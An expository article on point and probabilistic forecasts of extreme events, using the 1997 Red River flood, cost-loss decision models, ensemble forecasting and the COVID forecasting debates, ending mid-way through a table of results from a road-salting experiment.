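# Point and Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Events: Using and Evaluating Predictive Intervals

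## What a forecast of an extreme event can tell its user

A forecast is a statement about a quantity nobody yet knows, such as the height a river will reach in spring or next week's loss on a portfolio. A point forecast gives one number. A probabilistic forecast gives a range and the probability that the quantity will fall within it, or the probabilities of all possible values. The difference often matters little for everyday outcomes, because small errors do little harm. It matters much more for record floods and market crashes, where a few large outcomes cause most of the damage and the most likely value may be far from any of them.

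The Red River flows between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. At the end of February 1997, before that April's flood, the US National Weather Service published an outlook for the river's spring crest, the highest level the water would reach. It forecast 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49.0 feet if a normal amount did. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. City officials took the 49 feet, added a 3-foot buffer and prepared for 52, according to *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), a National Research Council workshop summary.

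A blizzard struck the valley on April 5 and 6. The National Weather Service kept its forecast at 49 feet for another week while it worked out how much water the new snow held. It raised the forecast to 50 feet on April 14, then in steps to 54 feet over the next four days. By then the levees were failing, all of them at river levels between 51.6 and 53.0 feet, according to the Service's timetable. The river crested on April 22 at 54.35 feet. According to FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022), 90% of Grand Forks' 52,500 residents evacuated and the flood damaged 83% of the city's homes. No deaths were directly attributable to the flooding. The *Executive Summary* of the Service's review put the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion, out of about $4 billion for the whole event.

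The outlook missed by 5.35 feet, or roughly 10%, which was an ordinary error. The National Research Council pointed out that forecasts of earlier floods at East Grand Forks had also been off by about 10%, and 10% of 49 feet is about 5 feet. Anyone with a list of old forecasts and crests could have seen that a 3-foot buffer was thin. But the Service attached no numerical measure of uncertainty to any of its forecasts, and people supplied their own. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* reports from later interviews that some users had taken the crest forecast as a maximum and others as a certainty, while many had read 47.5 and 49 feet as the two ends of a range. In interviews by the policy researcher Roger Pielke, quoted in *El Niño Policy Issues* from Oceanography in the 21st Century, officials who did see some uncertainty in the outlook put it at anything from 1 to 6 feet.

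Memory of the 1979 forecast made things worse. The Service had forecast a crest of 49 feet, and the river crested 0.2 feet lower. But the Service issued that forecast four days before the crest, when the water was already above 48 feet. Three weeks earlier, it had been predicting 34 feet.

The forecast of 49 feet was reasonable. On April 3, before the blizzard, the river model projected a crest well below that level, and without the storm the river would probably have stayed within the outlook, according to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*. But the forecast didn't indicate how far from 49 feet the crest might plausibly be. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, faults both forecasters and officials for planning around what they thought most likely and giving too little thought to a worst case.

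### The forms a forecast can take

After the flood, users disagreed about what kind of forecast they would have preferred. Some wanted a single best number. Others wanted a range, though a few of them only if it was narrow. Still others asked the National Weather Service for the chances of exceeding each of several levels. A forecaster can derive all of these from the predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities the forecaster gives to all possible values of the outcome.

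Suppose the Service had such a distribution for the 1997 crest, and that it was normal (bell-shaped), with a mean of 49 feet and a standard deviation of 3 feet. It would then put 90% of the probability within about 5 feet of the mean, which is one way to interpret the 10% error of past forecasts. These numbers are invented, because the Service had none for the Red River, but they show how to derive each form of forecast from the distribution.

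| Form | How to get it from the distribution | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | Choose one summary, here the median | 49 feet |
| Quantile | Find the value that the outcome stays below with a given probability | 95% quantile: 53.9 feet |
| Prediction interval | Take a lower and an upper quantile, here 5% and 95% | 90% interval: 44.1 to 53.9 feet |
| Threshold probability | Add up the probability above a chosen level | 16% chance of passing 52 feet |
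| Ensemble | Draw many possible outcomes | 40 simulated crests, about 6 of them above 52 feet |

A forecaster with the whole distribution can produce every row, but a user who has only the first row cannot derive the others. The threshold probability is the row most directly relevant to a levee, although whether a 16% chance justifies more sandbags depends on what the sandbags cost and what they would save.

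A standard deviation of 5 feet is another fair reading of "a 10% error". With this wider distribution, the point forecast stays at 49 feet, but the chance of passing 52 feet rises from 16% to 27%, and the chance of passing 54.35 feet, the level the river reached, rises from about 4% to 14%. The first probability increases less than twofold and the second almost fourfold. The farther the threshold is above the point forecast, the more the probability of passing it depends on the spread, which a point forecast omits.

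Forecasters can't write down the curve for a river directly, so they build it from an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same outcome whose spread represents the uncertainty. They start a river model from today's snow and soil moisture and run it forward once with the weather from each of many past years. Sorting the resulting crests gives a distribution that they can read at any level. In 1997 the Service was trying this procedure on the Des Moines River but had not set it up for the Red River. It had done so by 2009. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo, upstream of Grand Forks. That is much the same kind of number as the 49 feet forecast in 1997, but this time the public also got the probability.

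### An interval for the average and an interval for the outcome

Confidence intervals and prediction intervals are easy to confuse. A confidence interval is a range for an unknown fixed quantity, such as a long-run average. A prediction interval, also called a predictive interval, is a range meant to contain the next outcome with a stated probability.

A six-sided die shows the difference between a confidence interval and a prediction interval. Suppose someone who does not know the die's long-run average rolls it 100 times and computes a 95% confidence interval for that average. The interval will run from about 3.2 to 3.8, and after 10,000 rolls it will have narrowed to about 3.47 to 3.53. The 95% prediction interval for the next roll is 1 to 6, no matter how many times the die has been rolled. No roll can land inside either confidence interval, because the die has no face between 3.2 and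 3.8.

The same thing happens with quantities that vary smoothly. Take *n* past outcomes from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ, and let *z* be the multiplier for the chosen probability (1.96 for 95%). Then the two intervals are

- for the mean: sample average ± *z*σ√(1/*n*)
- for the next outcome: sample average ± *z*σ√(1 + 1/*n*)

As *n* grows, the width of the confidence interval falls toward zero, but the width of the prediction interval falls only to *z*σ because more data cannot remove the scatter of the outcomes. With 100 past outcomes, the prediction interval is already ten times as wide as the confidence interval.

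Decisions about extreme events need a prediction interval, which gives a range for a future outcome. A levee has to hold this year's crest, and knowing the average spring crest to within an inch doesn't show how high this year's could be. People often confuse a prediction interval with a confidence interval for the average, which is easy to do when both appear as a range labeled "95%". A shaded band around a trend line may well show only the uncertainty about the line itself, and a reader who takes it for the range of future outcomes will greatly underestimate how much they can vary.

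### Which number is "the forecast"?

In the bell-shaped example, the mean and the median are both 49 feet, so it doesn't matter which one the forecaster meant. Many of the quantities that do great damage have lopsided distributions, with a long tail on one side. Their mean and median usually differ, so the user needs to know which one the forecast gives.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulates an asset value that is the square of a normally distributed variable with mean zero and variance σ². The asset value has mean σ² and median 0.455σ². A forecaster penalized for squared error should report the mean, and one penalized for absolute error should report the median. If the penalty is the error relative to the forecast, the best answer is 2.366σ². All three forecasts come from the same distribution, but none gives much information about its tail. The 95% quantile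 is about 3.84σ², more than eight times the median.

Confusion over which quantity a point forecast should report can make a well-informed forecaster score worse than an uninformed one. In Gneiting's simulation of 100,000 days, one forecaster knew the true process and reported the true mean each day. Another, the "pessimist", answered 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and the informed forecaster reported the mean. Gneiting attributes this confusion to the way people ask for forecasts, and quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams on forecasters who must give a "best prediction" without being told what "best" means.

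The National Weather Service got the 49-foot figure by running its model with normal future precipitation, and the resulting crest need not be the mean or median of any distribution. Its reviewers compared past outlooks with past crests only afterward. At East Grand Forks, the river had equaled or exceeded the higher outlook figure in 6 of 12 years, so the Service concluded that the figure was approximately a median, not the ceiling that some officials had taken it to be.

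A single number can describe the tail well if it is the right quantity and is labelled. For example, banks use value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a small stated probability, and *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) describes it as essentially a quantile. A 95% quantile for the crest would have been as short as "49 feet" and far more useful to someone deciding how high to build.

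### Rare, far out, or beyond the record

"Extreme" can mean that an outcome is rare, so the forecaster gives it a small probability. It can also mean that the outcome is many feet or dollars from the center of the distribution, or that it falls outside the range of past measurements.

An event can be extreme by historical standards and still be likely under current conditions. A 49-foot crest would have broken the 1979 record, but with the snow on the ground in February 1997, it had close to an even chance of occurring. An event's rarity also doesn't determine how far it lies from the center of the distribution. In a normal distribution, the value that outcomes exceed one time in a hundred is only about 40% farther from the center than the value they exceed one time in twenty, but in a heavy-tailed distribution it can be several times as far.

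Outcomes beyond the record are the hardest to forecast. Counting years is enough to find the chance of a new record. If the next year is interchangeable with the 100 years before it, the chance that it exceeds them all is 1 in 101, whatever the shape of the distribution. But counting can't show how far the new record will exceed the old one, and at Grand Forks the margin was 5.55 feet. To estimate the margin, a forecaster has to extend a model beyond the observed range, where there are no data to check it.

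The weak part of the Red River forecast was the rating curve, which converts a flow of water into a river level. The US Geological Survey builds these curves from measurements and does not normally extend them past the highest flow it has observed, so the Weather Service extended the curve itself by logarithmic extrapolation. But the river is almost flat there and water backs up, so the same flow can produce quite different river levels. According to the National Weather Service, hydrologists who analyzed the flood afterward found a gap of about 3.8 feet between the simulated level and the real one. They attributed 2.0 feet to the effects of the flat channel, 0.8 to bridges and 0.4 to a peak in flow that the simulation had missed, which left 0.6 unexplained. In those last days the forecasters raised their forecast from 50 to 54 feet because they were losing confidence in the curve, although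 their estimate of the flow had not changed.

An ensemble alone would not have corrected this. Forty runs, each using a different year's weather, would have captured the chance of a late blizzard, but they would all have come out too low if they had used the same faulty curve. The record of past errors has a similar weakness because it comes from floods at levels where the curve was based on measurements. That record happened to be about right in 1997, but this was not guaranteed.

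### Calibration and sharpness

A probabilistic forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the occasions on which a forecaster gives a 10% chance of flooding, about one in ten should bring a flood. A single event can rarely show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because outcomes with a 4% chance still occur about one time in 25. The old Red River outlooks look calibrated when treated as medians, since 6 of 12 crests were at or above the forecast figure. But a dozen cases are too few to distinguish a true 50% from a true 30%, and the count doesn't show whether the river exceeded the figure by an inch or by five feet.

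Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster who issued the same distribution every February, based on all the crests on record, might be well calibrated over the decades and still be of little help in 1997, because the forecast would not reflect that year's deep snow and wet soil. But a sharp forecast is not useful unless it is also calibrated. The supposed range of 47.5 to 49 feet was very sharp, but in half of the past outlooks the river had reached or passed the top of the range.

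## Working out what the decision needs from the forecast

In the invented distribution for the 1997 crest, the Red River had a 16% chance of passing 52 feet. That chance justifies higher levees only if they cost little enough compared with the damage they would prevent. Meteorologists have a simple model for such choices, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century.

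In the model, a user can pay a cost *C* to protect against some event. A user who doesn't pay loses *L* if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Protection works completely, and the user wants the lowest average expense over many such choices. If the event has probability *q*, protecting costs *C* whatever happens, and not protecting costs *qL* on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper when *C* < *qL*, which is the same as

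*q* > *C*/*L*

The fraction *C*/*L* is the cost-loss ratio, and the user should protect whenever the probability exceeds it. The flood did $3.6 billion of damage around Grand Forks. If higher levees could have prevented all of it, a 16% chance would have justified spending up to about $570 million on them. Someone with less to lose could reasonably do nothing at the same 16%, so a forecaster who doesn't know the user's ratio can't decide for the user when to act.

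### One forecast crest, different decisions

Suppose a town has a flood wall 7.5 m high and the forecast crest is 6.0 m. Raising the wall with sandbags would cost $1 million, and water over the wall would do $20 million of damage, so the town's cost-loss ratio is 5%. If the forecast errors are normal with mean zero, the right choice depends on their standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the error | 90% interval for the crest | Chance of flooding | Average loss without sandbags | Cheaper choice |
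|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 5.2 to 6.8 m | 0.1% | $27,000 | Do nothing |
| 1.0 m | 4.4 to 7.6 m | 6.7% | $1.34 million | Protect |
| 1.5 m | 3.5 to 8.5 m | 15.9% | $3.17 million | Protect |

The point forecast is 6.0 m in every row. An official who sees only that number will probably conclude that the wall has 1.5 m to spare. The choice changes at a forecast-error standard deviation of about 0.91 m, and the point forecast doesn't show whether the actual standard deviation is above or below that value.

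In this table, the town should protect whenever the upper end of the 90% interval is above the wall, and only then. This rule works here because the town's ratio happens to be 5%. The upper end of a central 90% interval is the 95% quantile, so it is above the wall exactly when the chance of flooding is above 5%.

Suppose a second town behind the same kind of wall would lose $100 million in a flood, so its ratio is 1%. With a standard deviation of 0.7 m, the interval ends at 7.15 m, below the wall, but the chance of flooding is 1.6%, so the town should protect itself. A third town would lose only $10 million, so its ratio is 10%. With a standard deviation of 1.0 m, the interval ends above the wall, but a 6.7% chance of losing $10 million doesn't justify spending $1 million. In general, a user should compare the wall with the quantile at 1 − *C*/*L*, which is the 99% quantile for the second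 town and the 90% quantile for the third.

Sandbags rarely stop all the damage, so Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, divide the cost by only the part of the loss that protection can prevent. If sandbags would save half of the first town's $20 million, its ratio rises to 10%, and a 6.7% chance no longer justifies them. Aversion to risk lowers the chance at which protection is worthwhile. A town that a $20 million loss would bankrupt may sensibly pay for sandbags at a 2% chance. Richardson shows that the rule keeps its form for such users if they replace money with utility, a number for how good or bad each outcome is for them.

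### What a forecast is worth to different users

The same model gives a way to measure how much a forecasting system saves a particular user. Let *o* be the long-run frequency of the event. Richardson compares three average expenses:

- Without a forecast, the user either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper, and pays the smaller of *C* and *oL*.
- With perfect forecasts, the user protects only when the event is coming and pays *oC*.
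- With the real forecasts, the user pays *C* for every hit and every false alarm, and *L* for every miss.

The relative value *V* is the saving from the real forecasts as a share of the saving from perfect ones. Write *r* for the cost-loss ratio, *H* for the hit rate (the share of events that came with a warning) and *F* for the false alarm rate (the share of non-events that came with one). Then

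*V* = [min(*r*, *o*) − *F*(1 − *o*)*r* + *Ho*(1 − *r*) − *o*] / [min(*r*, *o*) − *or*]

A value of 1 means the forecasts are as useful as perfect ones, 0 means they are no more useful than knowing the long-run frequency, and a negative value means the user would save money by ignoring them. *V* is highest, at *H* − *F*, for a user whose ratio equals *o*. Without a forecast, that user has no reason to prefer always protecting to never protecting, so they have the most to gain from information.

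Richardson calculated *V* for five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), covering the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. The event being forecast was more than 1 mm of rain in a day. ECMWF's single forecast gave users with ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it.

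Under the formula, a yes-or-no forecast has value only for ratios between the event's frequency after a "no" and its frequency after a "yes". Those limits therefore imply that rain followed about 20% of the "no" forecasts and about 60% of the "yes" forecasts. A user with a ratio of 0.1 should protect even at a 20% chance, and so should protect after either forecast. The forecast never changes what that user does.

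ECMWF's ensemble let each user act at their own probability threshold. All of them gained more from it than from the single forecast, and a much wider range of users gained something. Much of this advantage disappeared when Richardson applied one threshold to everybody.

Low ratios matter most in practice. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All are below 0.2, where the single rain forecast had no value.

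Newer systems show the same pattern. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), one-day forecasts of unusual warmth have value for ratios from 0.06 to 0.56 with a single forecast and from 0.01 to 0.71 with an ensemble. For unusual cold, the ranges are 0.05 to 0.71 and 0.01 to 0.89. These ranges are wider than Richardson's, but temperature one day ahead is much easier to forecast than rain five days ahead.

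### Why low ratios call for large ensembles

A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.02 has to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and a small ensemble is too coarse for that. With 14 members, the smallest share above zero is 1 in 14, or 7%. Suppose the true probability is 3% and each member is an independent draw from the right distribution. About 65% of the time, no member will predict the event, and the user will see no reason to protect. This happens 22% of the time with 50 members and almost never with 300.

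Zhu and colleagues found this problem in a real 14-member ensemble from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. One day ahead, the ensemble was better than single forecasts for most users, except those with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. By five days ahead, it was better for almost all users. But its value was negative at very low ratios, so users with those ratios would have done better to protect every time. Zhu and colleagues also had to correct the raw shares of members predicting an event before using them as probabilities. If an event happens only 40% of the time when half the members predict it, the user should treat its probability as 40%.

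In Richardson's idealized calculations, increasing an ensemble from 10 members to 50 helps every user. Beyond 50, the gains go mainly to users with low cost-loss ratios, and for an event with a frequency of 1% they continue up to several hundred members. According to *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), both AI and physics-based ensembles struggle to provide value for extremes of rain and wind at ratios below 0.01.

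An average over users can hide all of this. For rain above 20 mm in a day, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the users who benefited most in Richardson's analysis got about 0.6 of the value of perfect forecasts, but the average over users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios was only 0.06. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* points out that a common skill score based on the CRPS is an average of this kind, taken over all event thresholds as well.

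Electric utilities have to decide whether to move repair crews before a storm. Outages are rare, so forecasts are most useful for this decision at low cost-loss ratios. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) finds that AI weather forecasts have the highest value at a ratio of 0.022, close to the frequency of the outages. That peak value falls from 0.377 one day ahead to 0.302 five days ahead, so a utility that needs five days to move its crews still gets about 80% of the one-day value.

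These are potential values, which assume that users choose the best threshold and act on it. Users may get less value if they choose a threshold from a short record or if conditions later change, according to *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a reference page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research center.

### Choosing how much

Many decisions are about an amount. A relief agency has to decide how many tents to store, and a bank how much money to hold against losses. Suppose each tent the agency is short costs *u* and each unused tent costs *v*. Storing one more tent saves *u* if someone needs it and wastes *v* if nobody does, so it is worthwhile if the chance that someone will need it exceeds *v*/(*u* + *v*). This is the cost-loss rule applied to one tent at a time. The agency should therefore stock up to the *u*/(*u* + *v*) quantile of the forecast for the number of tents needed.

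If being one tent short is nine times as bad as having one left over, the best stock is the 90% quantile of demand. For normally distributed demand with a mean of 1,000, that is 1,256 tents if the standard deviation is 200 and 1,513 if it is 400. An agency that stocked only the point forecast of 1,000 tents would run short half the time in both cases. The median is the best stock only when a missing tent and a spare one are equally bad, as Gneiting's penalty for absolute error assumes.

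Uncertainty also raises the average damage when damage grows faster than the outcome. Suppose flood damage in millions of dollars is the square of the water's depth in meters. A depth of exactly 2 m does $4 million of damage. If the depth is equally likely to be 1 m or 3 m, the average damage is $5 million, and if it is equally likely to be 0 m or 4 m, the average is $8 million. The mean depth is 2 m in all three cases, so putting it into the damage formula always gives $4 million. The flood wall is a more extreme case. A crest of exactly 6.0 m does no damage, but with a standard deviation of 1.0 m around that height, the average loss is $1.34 million.

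Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) point out in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that growth has the same effect in epidemics. An outbreak of 100 cases that grows continuously at 10% a day reaches about 2,000 after 30 days. If the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the outbreak reaches about 450 or 9,000. The average of those two outcomes is about 4,700, more than twice the 2,000 reached at the average rate of 10%.

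### When one number is enough, and when an interval is too little

A point forecast is enough when costs are proportional to the outcome. A city that pays contractors $50 for each ton of snow they remove should budget $50 times the mean tonnage, however uncertain the winter is. The forecast must be the mean, because if the median is lower, a city that budgets for the median will run short over the years.

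A point forecast is also enough when no plausible outcome would change the action. If the forecast crest is 2.0 m, the town behind the 7.5 m wall doesn't need to act under any of the three standard deviations in the table. Somebody still has to know roughly how large the forecast errors can be.

An interval doesn't give enough information for a decision when much of the risk lies beyond its end. In the first row of the table, the forecast is a normal distribution with a 90% interval of 5.2 to 6.8 m and a 0.1% chance of flooding. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, can have the same 90% interval and give a 1.2% chance of flooding, almost nine times as much. The town with the 1% ratio should protect itself if the t distribution is right but not if the normal one is, and it can't tell from the interval which is right.

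The first town needs only the probability of passing the wall, because it loses $20 million whether the water is a centimeter too high or two meters too high. If damage keeps growing with the water level, the town also needs to know how far the water might go. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected damage from outcomes above a threshold *K* as a sum of two terms. Where damage equals the outcome and *P*(*x*) is the probability of exceeding *x*,

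expected damage above *K* = *K* · *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity

The first term treats every outcome above the threshold as if it equaled the threshold, and the second adds the excess. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, *P*(*x*) is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the second term equals the first divided by α − 1, so it is half the first for α = 3, equal to it for α = 2, and ten times it for α = 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the second term is infinite.

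### The dispute over heavy-tailed quantities

Infinite expected damage is at the center of an argument that began in 2020 over forecasts of COVID-19. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths in major pandemics over about 2,500 years and found a tail so heavy that the mean appeared to be infinite. From this and related results, Taleb and colleagues concluded that single forecasts of such quantities violate "both common sense and probability theory".

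Taleb and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lopsided distribution whose tail is milder than that of pandemic deaths. Of its outcomes, 85% fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of the mean, so a correct forecast of the mean would usually look far too high. Past data don't help much either. They calculate that for a Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 1.13, an average over 10¹⁴ observations is about as reliable as an average over 30 observations from a normal distribution.

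This is a good argument against forecasting the death toll of the next pandemic with one number. A pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite, and Taleb and colleagues call the risk only "apparently infinite". But a mean that depends almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the record is nearly as useless to a forecaster as an infinite one. The argument is much weaker for a forecast of next week's hospital admissions in a city where an epidemic is already under way, because current case counts rule out most of the extreme outcomes in the historical distribution.

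Taleb and colleagues also argue that more uncertainty makes the case for precaution clearer, as when passengers who doubt the pilot's skill get off the plane. The flood wall example partly supports them, since a wider spread changed the decision from "do nothing" to "protect". But the effect depends on where the threshold is. If the forecast crest were 8.0 m, above the wall, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.5 m would lower the chance of flooding from 84% to 63%, and protection would no longer be worthwhile for a user with a ratio of 70%. Users who face ruin have very low ratios, so for them a wider spread usually favors protection. Taleb and colleagues restrict their precautionary rule to cases of ruin, specifically systemic risks that multiply as they spread.

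Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) took the opposing side of the same exchange in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They blame the failures on poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that shift with small changes in the inputs, groupthink and selective reporting, among other things. They want forecasters to model whole predictive distributions and to keep checking them against results. The two sides are therefore closer on point forecasts than the tone of the exchange suggests.

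Later evaluations support much of the complaint. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* compared the case forecasts collected by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a baseline that kept case counts constant. About two-thirds of the models were no more accurate than the baseline. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead. In the growth phases of three large waves, when hospitals most needed warning, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% prediction intervals.

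The two evaluations reached different conclusions about ensembles, which combine several forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting*, which scored whole intervals, found that ensembles did better than other approaches. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, which measured the percentage error of point forecasts, found that no type of model, including ensembles, was consistently best from wave to wave. Both findings could be right, because an ensemble may have a better spread without having a better center.

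The statistician Andrew Gelman largely sides with Taleb in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). He notes that Ioannidis had himself estimated in April 2020 that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season, and that the June article on failed forecasts didn't mention this error. He also describes a columnist who criticized the upper bounds of the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's earlier forecasts for exceeding the actual deaths, as upper bounds usually do. Gelman agrees with Taleb that point forecasts are "close to useless" here, but adds that "distributional forecasts are really hard".

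Taleb and colleagues think this is still too generous. A distribution built from past outcomes will lack the largest ones, and under very heavy tails those hold nearly all the information about risk. They prefer extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a model to the largest observations and extends it beyond them. They point to the Netherlands, where engineers use it to set the height of dykes. However, a height that the sea will exceed only with a small stated probability is a quantile, which is itself a single number.

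#### Probabilities of rare events

Taleb and colleagues had also attacked "superforecasting", the research program that finds and trains people who are unusually good at estimating the probabilities of world events. They called it a "masquerade" because its tournaments use yes-or-no questions, while the harm from a pandemic or a war has no practical upper limit. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the program was never meant to measure tails. The US intelligence community had sponsored it to improve analysts' judgments, and the questions chosen were ones that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes answer.

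Their main argument is that a forecaster's accuracy is separate from the level at which someone sounds the alarm. In their illustration, when each group catches half of the real threats, ordinary forecasters raise false alarms on 31% of the harmless cases and superforecasters on 16%. A more cautious user can lower the alarm level until the superforecasters catch 84% of the threats, but their false alarms then rise to 50% of the harmless cases. Ordinary forecasters would raise false alarms on 67% to catch as many threats. The hit rate and false alarm rate are the *H* and *F* of Richardson's formula. A higher hit rate for the same false alarm rate makes the forecast more valuable to any user who acts on it, and the cost-loss ratio determines how cautious that user should be.

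Tetlock and colleagues add that precaution needs probabilities. A government can't prepare for every catastrophe someone describes, so it has to judge which ones are too unlikely to prepare for. This objection is hard to answer within Taleb's framework. If the expected loss is infinite for any probability above zero, every such threat justifies any expense, and the threats can't be ranked. Taleb and colleagues do exclude "frivolous risk claims" by limiting precaution to one class of processes, but a government may still face several threats in that class and have money to address only one.

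Tetlock and colleagues concede, however, that nobody had tested whether their superforecasting methods work for rare catastrophes, and they see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to fall toward zero as events become rarer. A good record on events with a 10% to 90% chance doesn't establish that a forecaster can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues used the two-term formula to argue that skill at predicting the probability of passing a threshold "provides no information" about the expected damage beyond it. A change in the shape of the distribution can make large outcomes rarer but so much worse that the expected damage rises. They also showed that small errors in a probability can become huge errors in the matching threshold. With a tail index of 0.5, halving the probability quadruples the threshold.

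The formula is correct, but "no information" is too strong. For a Pareto tail with index α above 1, the two terms add up to *K* · *P*(*K*) · α/(α − 1). Doubling the probability doubles the expected damage, so a better estimate of the probability helps if the tail index is roughly known. But the index may matter far more. Lowering α from 2 to 1.1 raises the last factor from 2 to 11, and yes-or-no questions about a single threshold can't reveal such a change. Questions about several thresholds could reveal part of it, but only up to the highest threshold for which anyone can judge the answers.

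The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities would change any decision. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make. By the cost-loss rule, this change matters only to users whose ratios lie between those figures, and there may be very few of them. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That increase would change the best action for everyone with a ratio between 1% and 10%, a range that includes most of the real ratios on Richardson's list.

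### When losses compound and trust declines

The cost-loss model treats each occasion separately. It assumes that a second missed storm causes the same loss *L* as the first, and that users respond to a warning as readily after nine false alarms as after none. Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, argue that these assumptions are wrong for extreme events. Damage from one event can leave roads, power lines and emergency services less able to cope with the next, and people who have acted on several false alarms may ignore a later warning.

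The framework keeps Richardson's relative value but adds penalties that grow with consecutive errors. Suppose the penalty doubles with each successive miss. Three misses in a row then produce a loss of *L* + 2*L* + 4*L* = 7*L*, while three isolated misses still produce 3*L*, as any three misses would in the original model. Two forecasting systems with the same hit rate can therefore differ in value if one makes its errors in clusters. A separate penalty for repeated false alarms represents the loss of trust and lowers the value of a system that detects more events by issuing many more warnings.

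Olivetti and colleagues compared two ECMWF systems, the physics-based IFS HRES and the AI-based AIFS, using five-day forecasts of temperature and wind from March 2024 to March 2025 (*Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts*, 2026). In some cities in Southern Europe, the better system differed between users in the same city, depending on how much protection cost them. The physics-based system detected more of the extremes and was better when protection was cheap, while the AI system raised fewer false alarms and was better when protection was expensive.

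The news site Devdiscourse reports in *AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds* that the comparison covered twelve cities in Asia and Southern Europe, and that in some scenarios the penalties doubled or quadrupled with repeated errors. These penalties often sharply reduced the value of the forecasts and left some wind forecasts with little or none.

The penalties are assumptions, and Olivetti and colleagues find that the results are highly sensitive to them. A year of forecasts also contains few runs of consecutive extremes in any one city, so a handful of events can determine which system appears better. Measurements of how people behave would be a better basis for the penalties, but they are scarce. Farkas, Linsenmeier and colleagues reviewed 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports in *The Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*. They found that most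 studies used theoretical models, fewer used observations, and fewer still used experiments. Until someone measures how quickly people stop responding to false alarms, a city can use the framework to check whether its choice of forecast depends on that rate.

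## Whether people decide better when shown the uncertainty

Richardson's relative values assume an ideal user, but real people may misread or ignore a 20% chance, and could then make worse decisions with a probability than with a single number. Researchers have tested this mostly with a game about icy roads.

### The road-salt task

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, devised the game using methods from experimental economics. People who saw the chance of freezing along with the temperature forecast made better decisions than people who saw the temperature alone. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, ran a longer version with students at the University of Washington, under the psychologist Susan Joslyn. Each student manages a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each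 simulated night:

1. The student sees a forecast of the lowest temperature, such as 35°F, and rates how much they trust it.
2. The student either pays $1,000 to salt the roads or pays nothing.
3. The student guesses what the temperature will be.
4. The computer shows the actual temperature. If it is 32°F or below and the roads have no salt, the company pays a $6,000 penalty.

The game lasted 120 nights, with a budget of $36,000 for each 30-night month. Salting every night would leave $24,000 at the end, and students earned a real dollar for every $1,000 above that. The cost-loss ratio was one sixth, so they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

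In LeClerc's first experiment, 304 students saw the same temperature forecasts. One group saw only the forecasts. A second also saw the probability of freezing, and a third saw that probability as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth got advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule. LeClerc judged each decision by its average cost at the true probability, so that luck didn't affect the result.

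| What students saw | Average cost above the best possible, per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Didn't salt when they should have | Salted when they shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 51% | 30% |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.21 | 51% | 22% |
| Temperature and probability | $223 | 2.58 | 65% | 10% |
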